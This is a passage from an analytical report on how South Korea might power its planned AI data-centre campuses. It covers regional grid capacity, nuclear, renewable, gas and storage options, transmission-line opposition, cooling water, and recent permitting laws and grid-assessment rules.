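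**Gangwon.** GS's campus at Donghae could use some of the output that the company's nearby power plant can't send elsewhere. Even so, *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026) described supplying the large amount of power needed as the project's main unsolved problem. The PPA in the title is a power purchase agreement that would let plants held back by a lack of transmission lines sell directly to a nearby customer. The province proposed supplying the campus in stages through the Donghae and Bukpyeong substations.

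Much of the idle capacity on this coast is in coal plants. The government wants to close all coal plants by 2040, only about ten years after the second half of the campus is due to open. GS would then need another source, and Donghae might need long transmission lines to bring that power in, although it was supposed to do without them.

Yeongnam, in the south-east, has most of the country's reactors, as well as gas plants, including one beside SK's site at Ulsan. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the region's effective capacity exceeds its peak demand by 15.9 GW. SK's 3 GW would use less than a fifth of that surplus.

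Other regions use much of this surplus, especially at peak demand, so each gigawatt used in Ulsan leaves one less for Seoul. Using the power locally does free capacity on the lines north, which are slow to build, and the government has more than one place to generate the replacement power. New chip plants in Honam could also claim some of the surplus. Wood Mackenzie suggests strengthening the lines from Yeongnam so that southern reactors could supply them.

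**Honam**, in the south-west, has the country's best conditions for renewables. On some days it already produces more solar power than the grid can take, and KEPCO makes solar farms cut their output. Hong Yu-gil, who runs a solar company in Yeonggwang, said the cuts had become so frequent that owners felt the authorities were telling them to die, 김 (2026) reported in *툭하면 태양광 출력제어… 1시간당 79만원 손해*. The headline gives the loss as 790,000 won an hour. After his company's solar farm was finished in 2021, KEPCO installed a switch to turn it off remotely, but Hong said no one mentioned cuts at the time.

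Kim Sook of the national solar association, which has about 30,000 members, told Segye Ilbo that the government had issued permits for solar farms but acted too slowly on power lines and the imbalance between regions. President Lee told his cabinet on 29 September that it made no sense to send Honam's renewable power all the way to the capital, and called for policies to handle that power within the region, according to the news site Pressian.

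A data centre could use some of this solar power, but it would still need electricity after sunset. Wood Mackenzie expects the planned chip and data-centre cluster to raise Honam's peak demand from 11.8 to 19.1 GW. It forecasts 16.8 GW of effective capacity in 2030, which is 2.3 GW less than that peak. SK's data centres would account for at most about 1 GW of the 7.3 GW increase, and chip plants for nearly all the rest.

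That shortfall is probably too high for 2030. It compares that year's capacity with demand once the whole cluster is finished, and the first chip plants are due to start only around 2030. Honam can also import power from other regions. But the calculation does show how little solar contributes when demand is highest. Wood Mackenzie says closing the 2.3 GW gap would take 19.5 GW of new solar, so each gigawatt of panels counts for only about 0.12 GW at peak. Building that much in five years would mean adding 3.9 GW a year, nearly six times what Honam added in 2025.

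S&P Global seems to contradict this forecast, projecting that Honam will produce 223 per cent of its own electricity needs by 2050. Both could be right, because a region can produce far more electricity than it uses over a year and still run short on a windless winter evening.

**Chungcheong**, in the centre of the country, is the hardest region to judge. S&P Global expects it, along with Honam and Jeju, to have some of the largest cuts to solar output in the next few years, so new customers could help by using the surplus at midday. South Chungcheong also has the country's largest group of coal power stations. When they close, data centres could use their strong grid connections if another region supplied the power.

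The lines from Honam to the centre are already congested in spring. A data centre in Chungcheong would be at the northern end of those lines, so it couldn't relieve the congestion and might add to it. Naver's 200 MW at Sejong is too small to make much difference, but SK's planned 1 GW could. SK hasn't said where in the region it will build.

Asia Economy's *No Future Without Power Grids* describes how KEPCO's largest line projects are still mostly designed to carry power from the provinces to Seoul. One is a set of undersea cables up the west coast, which S&P Global expects to start operating in the early 2030s. Wood Mackenzie thinks the cables could be smaller than the planned 8 GW if Honam uses more of its own power. Data centres in the provinces don't have to wait for these lines, but they need new substations and short local lines, which KEPCO has to build at the same time as the long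 ones.

### The supply options, with dates

The table shows how much energy the main options would produce, assuming that reactors run at 85 per cent of capacity. For comparison, phase one would use about 59 TWh a year and the full target 129 TWh.

| Option | Size | Date | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind target | 100 GW, including existing plants | 2030 | 150 TWh |
| Longer life for the Hanbit reactors | About 2 GW | Before 2035 | 15 TWh, kept rather than added |
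| Small modular reactors | 0.7 GW | 2035 | 5 TWh |
| Two approved large reactors | 2.8 GW | 2037–38 | 21 TWh |
| Four more large reactors | 5.6 GW if they are the same size | Under discussion | 42 TWh |
| New gas plants | Not announced | Early 2030s | Depends how often they run |
| Batteries and pumped storage | Not announced | From now on | None, as they only store power |

**Renewables.** The government wants 80 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind by 2030. The Korea Energy Economics Institute estimates that they would generate about 150 TWh a year, Asia Business Daily reported. That is roughly 85 TWh more than all the country's renewables produce now, and the increase would cover phase one's annual use but not the full target's. Matching the annual use of a 1 GW data centre would take about 4.7 GW of this mix. On 29 September the climate ministry presented a reform of the grid so that it could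 take more than 100 GW of renewables by 2030, according to Newspim.

**Gas.** Vice Industry Minister Moon Shin-hak said in July that the country could rely at first on renewables, gas and storage, and add more nuclear power later. The climate minister said on 18 August that some increase in gas power was unavoidable, iNews24 reported. But in an interview on 11 September, he said he did not want to meet the new demand by expanding coal and gas (이, 2026, *AI 시대, 전력수요 3배 가까이 늘 수도*). He could reconcile the two statements by building more gas plants and running each one less.

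South Korea also has to bring in its gas by ship. It imports 93 per cent of its primary energy, and Shin (2026), a climate ministry official, said in *Korea's Electric Power Policy and Grid Modernization* that conflict in the Middle East had exposed how risky this is. For new gas plants, Wood Mackenzie recommends prioritising turbines made in South Korea, which could avoid the long wait for imported ones.

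The two approved nuclear reactors should get a construction permit in the early 2030s and open in 2037 or 2038, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026). In June the state nuclear company chose Yeongdeok, on the south-east coast, as the candidate site for them, and Gijang in Busan for a 0.7 GW small modular reactor, a compact design whose parts can be made in series in a factory. Power Technology gives 2035 as the date for small modular reactors, while World Nuclear News says only that they will come by 2038. The 2035 date is optimistic, because no company has yet run one commercially in South Korea.

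One proposal would add four more large reactors to the Hanbit and Saeul nuclear plants, in Yeonggwang and Ulsan. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the government would look for ways to shorten the nine to ten years a reactor usually takes. Even a reactor approved today and built in eight years would not open until the very end of 2034.

Keeping old reactors running is much faster. About 3 GW of Hanbit's 5.9 GW is due to retire by 2035, and Wood Mackenzie calls a ten-year extension the quickest way to secure more dependable capacity in Honam. No other nuclear decision still to be made could help much before 2035.

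**Coal.** In September, the climate ministry and the planning committee presented a plan to end coal power by 2040, according to Enerdata's *South Korea details plans to phase out coal-fired power by 2040* (2026). They may keep up to ten units as an emergency reserve, the Electronic Times reported. Coal plants generate about 173 TWh a year, so replacing their output would take more electricity than supplying every data centre in the 18.4 GW target.

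Replacing coal and supplying the data centres and new chip plants would together take about 440 TWh a year by around 2040. Meeting the 2030 renewables target would add 85 TWh to today's output. Nuclear power would add about 50 TWh if it reached the 248 TWh projected for 2038 in the 11th plan. The remaining 300 TWh or so would have to come from renewables built after 2030, gas, or more reactors, unless demand turns out much lower. Electric cars and heating would increase demand further.

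In October the government published a ten-year plan for carbon neutrality and growth with 1,000 trillion won of investment, according to Enerdata's *South Korea unveils USD747bn energy transition and decarbonisation plan to 2035* (2026). The total matches the official cost of the data centres, but it belongs to a separate plan.

### Reactors, or renewables with storage?

Supporters of nuclear power argue that chip plants and data centres need steady, high-quality power 24 hours a day, which reactors can supply without emitting carbon dioxide. The Korean Nuclear Society wants the government to check whether its industrial and electricity plans are consistent, and to publish a road map for more carbon-free power. Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute argues that renewables are necessary but not sufficient, because 150 TWh of renewable power falls well short of the 260 TWh that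 data centres and chip plants would need. Park also wants early decisions on reactors, because each year of delay leaves fewer options for carbon-free power after 2035.

The minister puts renewables first but accepts part of this case. He said relying entirely on renewables would be ideal but is extremely difficult for "an isolated power grid", Power Technology reported. South Korea has no power lines to its neighbours, so it can't import electricity when the wind drops.

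Park also told the JoongAng Daily that nuclear was effectively the only carbon-free source able to follow changes in demand. This argument is weaker, because reactors usually run at a steady output, and the ministry itself talks about compensating for their "rigidity" through flexible operation. Steady output suits data centres but makes reactors a poor match for a grid with too much solar power at noon.

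Those who favour renewables with storage say the country's main problem is a shortage of ways to move and store electricity. A representative of Solutions for Our Climate told iNews24 that bottlenecks in the grid and the power market were holding renewables back. On this view, adding large power stations and keeping coal in reserve to meet demand that companies haven't confirmed would send the energy transition backwards. The group wants the 12th plan to centre on storage and demand management, and to treat the new demand as a reason to speed up the transition.

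Jung Taek-jung of the Korea RE100 Council, which promotes corporate use of renewable power, told iNews24 that storage, market reform and paying customers to use less at busy times would get more out of the equipment the country already has. Lim Jae-min of the Energy Transition Forum said at the August forum that the government should first ask whether all the new industrial demand is necessary.

A 1 GW site that draws 0.8 GW on average would need about 13 GWh of batteries to get through 16 hours without useful sunshine, and phase one would need about 108 GWh. Those batteries still wouldn't last through a cloudy week. Battery owners in South Korea can earn money mainly through one central contract scheme, which Wood Mackenzie sees as one of the biggest obstacles to building more storage.

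For phase one, the supporters of renewables and storage have the better case because no new reactor can open in time. The choice is much harder for the late 2030s, when coal plants are due to close and the chip plants will be running. Supporters of renewables and of nuclear power agree that the country needs more storage and better transmission lines. They disagree mostly about what should supply power through long dark or windless spells. If neither side wins, gas will probably supply it.

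The public deliberation that has delayed the 12th plan may not settle this argument. In late November the experts who favour more reactors said they would stop taking part, and the organisers reduced a debate planned for 25 November to a briefing, according to *원전 공론화 '반쪽' 우려* (최, 2026). The citizens' panel is still due to meet, but its conclusions will carry less weight if one side is missing.

Opinion polls show majority support for nuclear power. In one by a state-run energy agency, 79 per cent of 2,000 respondents supported including new reactors in the plan. People who live near the sites may be less supportive. In Ulsan, a civic group collected more than 10,000 signatures in May against additional reactors.

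### Opposition to transmission lines

Power lines face more determined opposition than data centres do. Residents of Miryang, a town in the south-east, fought a 765-kilovolt line for years until KEPCO finished it in 2014, and a committee from Miryang and neighbouring Cheongdo is still campaigning. On 25 August it accused the government of exploiting the provinces by forcing through 3,800 km of high-voltage lines in 54 areas along the west coast to supply the chip complex at Yongin. It also says new laws that let private companies build parts of the grid give power companies special privileges that harm residents, and it wants the National Assembly to repeal them.

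This complaint is about Yongin, which is near Seoul and far from most of the power stations. Data centres in Ulsan or Donghae would need fewer long lines, so the government's regional policy addresses some of the committee's criticism. But the chip plants and data centres compete for the same KEPCO engineers and money, and a delay to one could hold up the other.

On 5 August, at a third meeting with representatives of affected areas, the ministry proposed cutting the number of new pylons by up to 40 per cent and burying more lines near housing, 이 (2026) reported in *기후부, 전력망 갈등 해법 내놨다*. It also offered a more open process for choosing routes, more support for affected areas and a share of the profits for residents. To reduce the need for lines, it would place chip plants, data centres and other large users near power stations and install large batteries in Honam. The ministry planned to consult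 further before finalising the proposals.

Burying lines should reduce opposition, but it costs much more and is hard to do over long distances at 345 kilovolts. It works better for the last stretch to a site. At Donghae, 장 reported, GS rerouted the underground cable around the market. A short cable like that is easier to move than a line that crosses several counties.

### Cooling water

Data centres that cool their computers by evaporation can use a lot of water. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, a common industry estimate, a 1 GW site would use about 27,000 tonnes a day. Phase one would use about 220,000 tonnes a day, and the full target about 490,000. Sites that circulate the same water in a closed loop need far less water but usually more electricity to remove the heat.

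Chip plants are a much bigger concern for water supply. Those in the mega projects would need 2.15 million tonnes a day, according to iNews24, more than all the tap water Honam uses. SK's gigawatt of data centres in Honam would add little more than 1 per cent to that, but would still compete for water in a region that may not have enough.

Jung reported in August that climate ministry officials plan to link existing water systems, reuse more wastewater, store water behind underground dams and use mobile desalination units. The officials have not said how much water each measure would provide or which data centres would get it. Reuse looks most useful for data centres because they don't need drinking-quality water.

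Water could matter most at Donghae, which has the largest single campus. Gangneung, a city further up the same coast, had such a severe drought in 2025 that the government declared a national disaster. GS's idea of cooling with sea water would avoid most of that risk, though returning warmer water to the sea might worry people who fish there.

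## Which laws and rules have been changed to speed up building?

South Korea has passed a law to speed up permits for AI data centres and amended three other laws to speed up power lines. None of these changes had shortened the wait for a phase-one site by early December 2026. The data-centre law doesn't take effect until March 2027, and GS got its permits at Donghae under the older rules. Of the changes still being prepared, the most useful for gigawatt campuses would put them at the front of the queue for grid reviews.

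| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI data centre law | Passed 7 May, in force from 10 March 2027 |
| No grid assessment for sites up to 50 MW outside the Seoul area | Draft, open for comment until 30 December |
| Priority for mega projects in grid assessments | Planned |
| Higher pass mark for data centres in the Seoul area | In force since 16 November |
| List of substations with spare capacity | Promised in June, partly online since 2022 |
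| Separate electricity tariff | Promised in June, no rates announced |
| Technical code for connecting AI data centres | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Private companies building transmission lines | Passed 20 August |

### The data-centre law is older than the target

The National Assembly passed a special act to promote the data-centre industry on 7 May 2026, more than seven weeks before the government announced the 18.4 GW target. The act merged four bills from the ruling party with two from the opposition, according to Shin & Kim. The government promulgated it on 9 June and formed a group to write the detailed rules, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*.

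The law's main aim is to speed up permitting. A developer will be able to send the science ministry one application covering the grid impact assessment, the building permit and a required consultation on energy use. The law also has what the ministry calls a "timeout", according to MLex's *South Korea passes special law to speed AI data-center expansion* (2026). If an agency hasn't refused a permit by the end of its legal review period, the permit counts as granted the next day. That period is 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for the energy consultation.

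The draft decree of 20 November adds some steps before those periods begin. 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, gives the timetable:

1. The science ministry has 7 days to send the application to the other agencies.
2. The agencies have 10 days to say whether the documents need correcting.
3. The ministry has 30 days to review the application and put it to the presidential committee on AI strategy.
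4. If the committee approves, the agencies start their own permit procedures.

If these periods run one after another, up to 47 days will pass before a 150-day grid assessment begins, for a total of about six and a half months plus any wait for the committee to meet. GS's assessment at Donghae took less than three months with help from the province. The single application will probably help most where local officials are slower, or where one late permit would hold up all the others.

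The law also allows the government to create special zones for AI data centres. A local government will have to submit plans for power, water, funding and the consent of residents, and the science ministry will have 90 days to review them. Since the law takes effect in March 2027, no zone is likely before June. Inside a zone, the state can help pay for power, water, roads, energy storage, fast telecoms links and facilities for local residents.

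The draft's smaller provisions cover parking and public art. Data centres employ few people for their size, so the draft cuts the number of parking spaces they need by 20 per cent and lets provinces and cities cut it further. Korean law requires large buildings to include public art in proportion to their floor area. The draft excludes all computer-room space from that calculation outside the capital region, and half of it inside the region.

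Bizhankook asked in *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly* whether "promotion without regulation" was acceptable. The law allows the ministry to set standards for consulting residents but doesn't require it to. The ministry now plans to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

Some lawmakers from Lee's own party want stricter rules. By early November, Chae Hyun-il and nine others had proposed requiring large AI data centres to get a separate permit from the local government, which would first have to consult residents. Chae represents part of Yeongdeungpo, a Seoul district with four data centres running and nine more planned, some of them beside schools, according to *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* (최, 2026). The bill leaves the definition of "large" to a later decree, so it could cover Ulsan and Donghae, although the complaints behind it came from Seoul.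 Companies worry that the new permit would have no clear standards or deadline.

### Why data centres can't buy directly from gas plants

In April the National Assembly's science committee approved a version of the law that would have let data centres buy electricity directly from gas-fired power stations. The climate ministry objected, and the clause had been removed by the final vote in May, according to 박 (2026), in *"LNG 직거래 막더니 전력망 규제까지"...AIDC 투자 차질 우려*.

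The clause would have applied only outside the Seoul area. SK would probably have gained a lot, because one of its companies owns a gas plant beside the Ulsan site and could have agreed a price directly with the data centre. Shin & Kim report that lawmakers dropped the clause over concerns that tying a gas plant to one customer could make the national grid harder to run. Gas plants can change their output quickly when demand or sunshine changes, and a plant committed to one data centre would be less able to do so. KEPCO would also have lost some of its largest new customers, who would have helped pay for the grid.

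The law does let data centres buy directly from renewable producers. This should suit foreign technology companies with clean-energy goals.

When lawmakers dropped the gas clause, the science and climate ministries agreed to work together on supplying data centres through the national grid. In August the climate ministry set up a group to write a grid code, a set of technical standards for connecting AI data centres. Such codes can require a site to stay connected during a fault and to help keep the voltage stable. The ministry worries that AI computing can change a site's electricity demand suddenly.

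Cho Kyung-tae of the opposition People Power Party argues that the government is contradicting itself by sending developers to the grid and then making it harder to connect. The ministry has a good technical case, since suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand could destabilise the whole grid. Cho's objection is stronger for projects that companies have already designed. By late October the ministry had not decided which sites the code would cover or when it would start, so developers at Ulsan and Donghae feared having to change their plans. Extra equipment also takes up space, and Park calculates that losing 1 per cent of the server space at a 1 GW site would reduce its computing capacity by 10 MW.

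### How the grid impact assessment works

The assessment comes from a law on distributed energy that took effect in June 2024. The government began a trial that August to stop large customers from crowding into areas already short of grid capacity. The assessment initially applied to customers seeking contracts for 10 MW or more. Permanent rules came into force on 16 November 2026.

Officials score each project out of 100, as 이 reported in the Electronic Times:

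| Part | What officials score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Spare supply capacity | 25 |
| Technical | How hard it would be to create spare capacity | 20 |
| Technical | Measures to limit the effect on power supply | 10 |
| Non-technical | Power self-sufficiency | 10 |
| Non-technical | Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Non-technical | Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
| Non-technical | Contribution to national policy | 10 |
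| Non-technical | Stability of the project | 5 |

The usual pass mark is 70, so even a project with the full 55 technical points needs another 15 for matters such as local jobs and government policy. It must also pass a separate check that the voltage will stay at a suitable level.

Officials can add or subtract up to 15 points depending on how well a project spreads demand around the country. The pass mark is 70 in the provinces and 75 near Seoul, so a provincial data centre that gained all 15 would need only 55 ordinary points to pass, while one near Seoul that lost all 15 would need 90.

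Developers disliked the assessment from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance... "Virtually a Ban Law"* reported complaints that companies had to prepare to have their finances and hiring assessed without knowing whether electricity was available.

The queue is now very long. Between August 2024 and June 2026, companies applied for 67.4 GW, of which data centres made up 62.8 GW, according to 최 (2026), in *"AIDC '알박기' 막아야"…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*. In a first review, KEPCO found that it could supply 39.9 GW of the total, but only 7 GW had finished the main review. About 33 GW was somewhere between the two. (An earlier count put approvals for data centres at only about 1 GW in March. Officials may have worked much faster in the spring, or the 7 GW may include other kinds of customer and projects that failed.)

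It's hard to tell how much of this delay the assessment causes. Many developers apply for power they may never use, so some of the 33 GW may be held up by a lack of money or customers. GS's quick result at Donghae suggests that a well-prepared project on a good site can pass in a few months.

### Gigawatt campuses gain little from the 50 MW exemption

The draft decree would exempt AI data centres outside the Seoul area with contracted power of 50 MW or less from the assessment. The government had considered a limit of 100 MW but chose the lower one partly because large sites could affect local grids, according to 강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*.

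To qualify as an AI data centre, a site needs at least 5 MW of AI equipment, or at least 250 kW if that makes up half of its computing power. The whole site must also be designed to use no more than 1.5 times the power of its computers, a ratio known as PUE. The science ministry expects a PUE of about 1.3 to 1.4 in operation, close to the 1.3 that many of the estimates above assume. A 50 MW site could hold about 25,000 to 29,000 GPUs at the power per GPU planned for Ulsan and Sejong.

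A 1 GW campus is 20 times the exemption's 50 MW limit. To build phase one under the exemption, developers would need 168 sites of 50 MW, more data centres than the whole country had in 2024. Even the first stages at the three named sites exceed the limit, at 103 MW in Ulsan, 100 MW in Donghae and 55 MW in Sejong.

Dividing a campus into 50 MW blocks probably wouldn't work either. Ulsan's first building is only 41 MW, for example, but under the outline 최 described in September, an extension's power is added to what the site already has. A developer might still try to put several companies on neighbouring plots, which would have the same effect on the local substation as one large site.

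The exemption would be more useful for data centres of 10 to 50 MW. These include the 20 MW project that OpenAI and SK have discussed for the south-west, and the small centres near industrial estates that Ha Jung-woo wants for running robots. In the trial, the 64 data-centre cases outside the Seoul area averaged about 109 MW, so many developers there were planning something larger, though a few very big projects may have raised the average.

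One of the government's two other measures for the larger sites is a fast track that would put the mega projects, and anyone using the single application, ahead of other projects in the assessment queue. 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026) compared it to an express train. The fast track would shorten the wait without making the assessment easier, but projects outside the programme could wait longer.

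The second would excuse sites of any size in the special zones from the non-technical part. This could save developers a lot of preparation, but they would still have to show that the grid can supply them. The climate ministry has to change its rules first, presumably including the pass mark of 70, since the technical part is worth only 55 points.

Both the exemption and the fast track could attract developers who want to reserve grid capacity and sell it later. The older rules give a company one year after the assessment to apply for a connection, and the November rules stop it from passing its assessment result to anyone else. The outline of the new decree that 최 reported on in September had no similar deadline for exempt sites. The November draft requires developers to name a construction date within a year of registering, but this only partly addresses the problem because they can still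 miss that date. The science ministry may propose further laws if the problem continues.

### The separate tariff is still a promise

In June the climate minister promised AI data centres their own electricity tariff to help them attract investment. At the end of October, Eo Gi-gu, a ruling Democratic Party lawmaker, was still urging the government to change how it calculates their basic charge, the part of a bill that depends on the size of the supply (정, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 전력망 정비·산업용 전기요금 개선 필요*).

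Eo was concerned that AI data centres start up in stages. A campus might contract for 1 GW but run only 100 MW in its first year. If the basic charge were based on the full contract, the campus would pay for ten times the capacity it was using. Charging only for the capacity in use would help developers, but KEPCO would then hold the rest for them unpaid.

A lower electricity price matters more to a company that owns only the data centre building than to one that also owns the computers. A cut of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would save a 1 GW site about 70 billion won a year. That is about 11 per cent of the yearly cost of the building, spread over 20 years, but less than 1 per cent of the yearly cost of replacing the computers. If all 18.4 GW were running, the same cut would reduce KEPCO's income by about 1.3 trillion won a year, and other customers might have to make up the difference.

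The promised list of substations would cost much less and could help sooner, because spare capacity is worth the most points in the grid assessment.

The government also declared AI data centres a national strategic industry in June. Han's account of the briefing mentions no benefit from this status alone. The status's practical value depends on the other measures and on the tax relief and public investment that the government has yet to settle.

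### Private companies can now build national power lines

Until this year, only KEPCO could build transmission lines. According to 김 (2026), in *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다*, the National Assembly opened the work to private companies on 20 August by amending three laws: the special act on the national power grid, the Electric Utility Act and the Electric Power Source Development Promotion Act. On the same day, planners raised their forecast of electricity demand because of the mega projects.

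The government wanted private money because it didn't think KEPCO had enough funds or staff to build the lines on time, according to 이데일리's *전력망 적기 구축, 한전 단독으론 한계* (2026). Major lines take about ten years partly because of residents' complaints and slow permits, according to 이 (2026), in *민원·인허가에 막힌 송전망…72조 투입해도 건설엔 10년 [전력 확보 전쟁③]*. Private companies could let more projects go ahead at once, but they would still face residents' complaints.

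The change comes too late for phase one to get any major new lines. If private builders took eight years instead of the usual ten, a line begun in December 2026 would open at the end of 2034, just in time for phase two.

Opponents object to who gains power as well as to the transmission lines. The committee from Miryang and Cheongdo that wants the three amendments repealed says they create a "corporate state" and weaken democratic control, according to 정 (2026), in *이재명정부의 전기본*. The committee also accuses the government of rushing public participation, and says the August forum on electricity demand was worse than one a single civic group could have organised.

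Part of this is campaign language, but the concern about powers is serious. The power development act covers permits and compulsory land purchase, and residents may be less willing to give up land to a private company than to KEPCO. Private investors will also expect a return, which electricity customers will probably pay for. The climate ministry's offer of fewer pylons and a share of the profits deals more directly with what residents want, but in August it was still a proposal.

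### The Alliance coordinates but doesn't decide

The AI Data Center Alliance, launched on 29 July, is a consultative body, according to Money Today's *Government launches AIDC Alliance… 18.4GW AI data center push gains momentum*. It brings ministries and companies together to discuss the 18.4 GW programme, but can't grant permits, allocate electricity or order a company to build. The science minister and Jung Jai-hun, SK Telecom's chief executive, lead it together. The 12 leading companies include Naver's cloud company and GS.

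The Alliance has three divisions, each led by a company, as W.Media reported:

| Division | Led by | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Naver Cloud | Testing Korean cloud and data-centre products at large scale |
| Supply | LG Electronics | Developing Korean servers, cooling and power equipment that work together |
| Foundation | Kakao, an internet company | Finding problems with permits, sites, electricity and training |

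A separate export task force will help Korean companies bid together for data centres abroad. They would offer design, construction, equipment and operation as one package, with the United Arab Emirates as one of the first markets. This could help Korean suppliers even if the country misses its own target, though foreign buyers will probably want to see large Korean data centres running first.

The Alliance still has some influence over the rules. The science ministry consulted the Alliance's divisions while drafting the November decree, so the companies that will use the exemptions helped shape them. SK Telecom has a particular interest, since SK has promised 82 per cent of the target. But the companies didn't get everything they might have wanted. The government chose the lower limit of 50 MW, and the climate ministry raised the pass mark near Seoul despite the industry's objections.

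Officials coordinate through a separate task force, which first met on 14 July and plans to meet every month. The science ministry runs it, and the industry, climate and land ministries and the financial regulator take part, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026). It covers sites, electricity, water and finance. It is better able than the Alliance to clear delays because its members come from the bodies that control permits and public money. Under the new law, the presidential committee on AI strategy will vote on individual applications and special zones. The climate ministry will still control the grid assessment rules, which matter most to a gigawatt campus.
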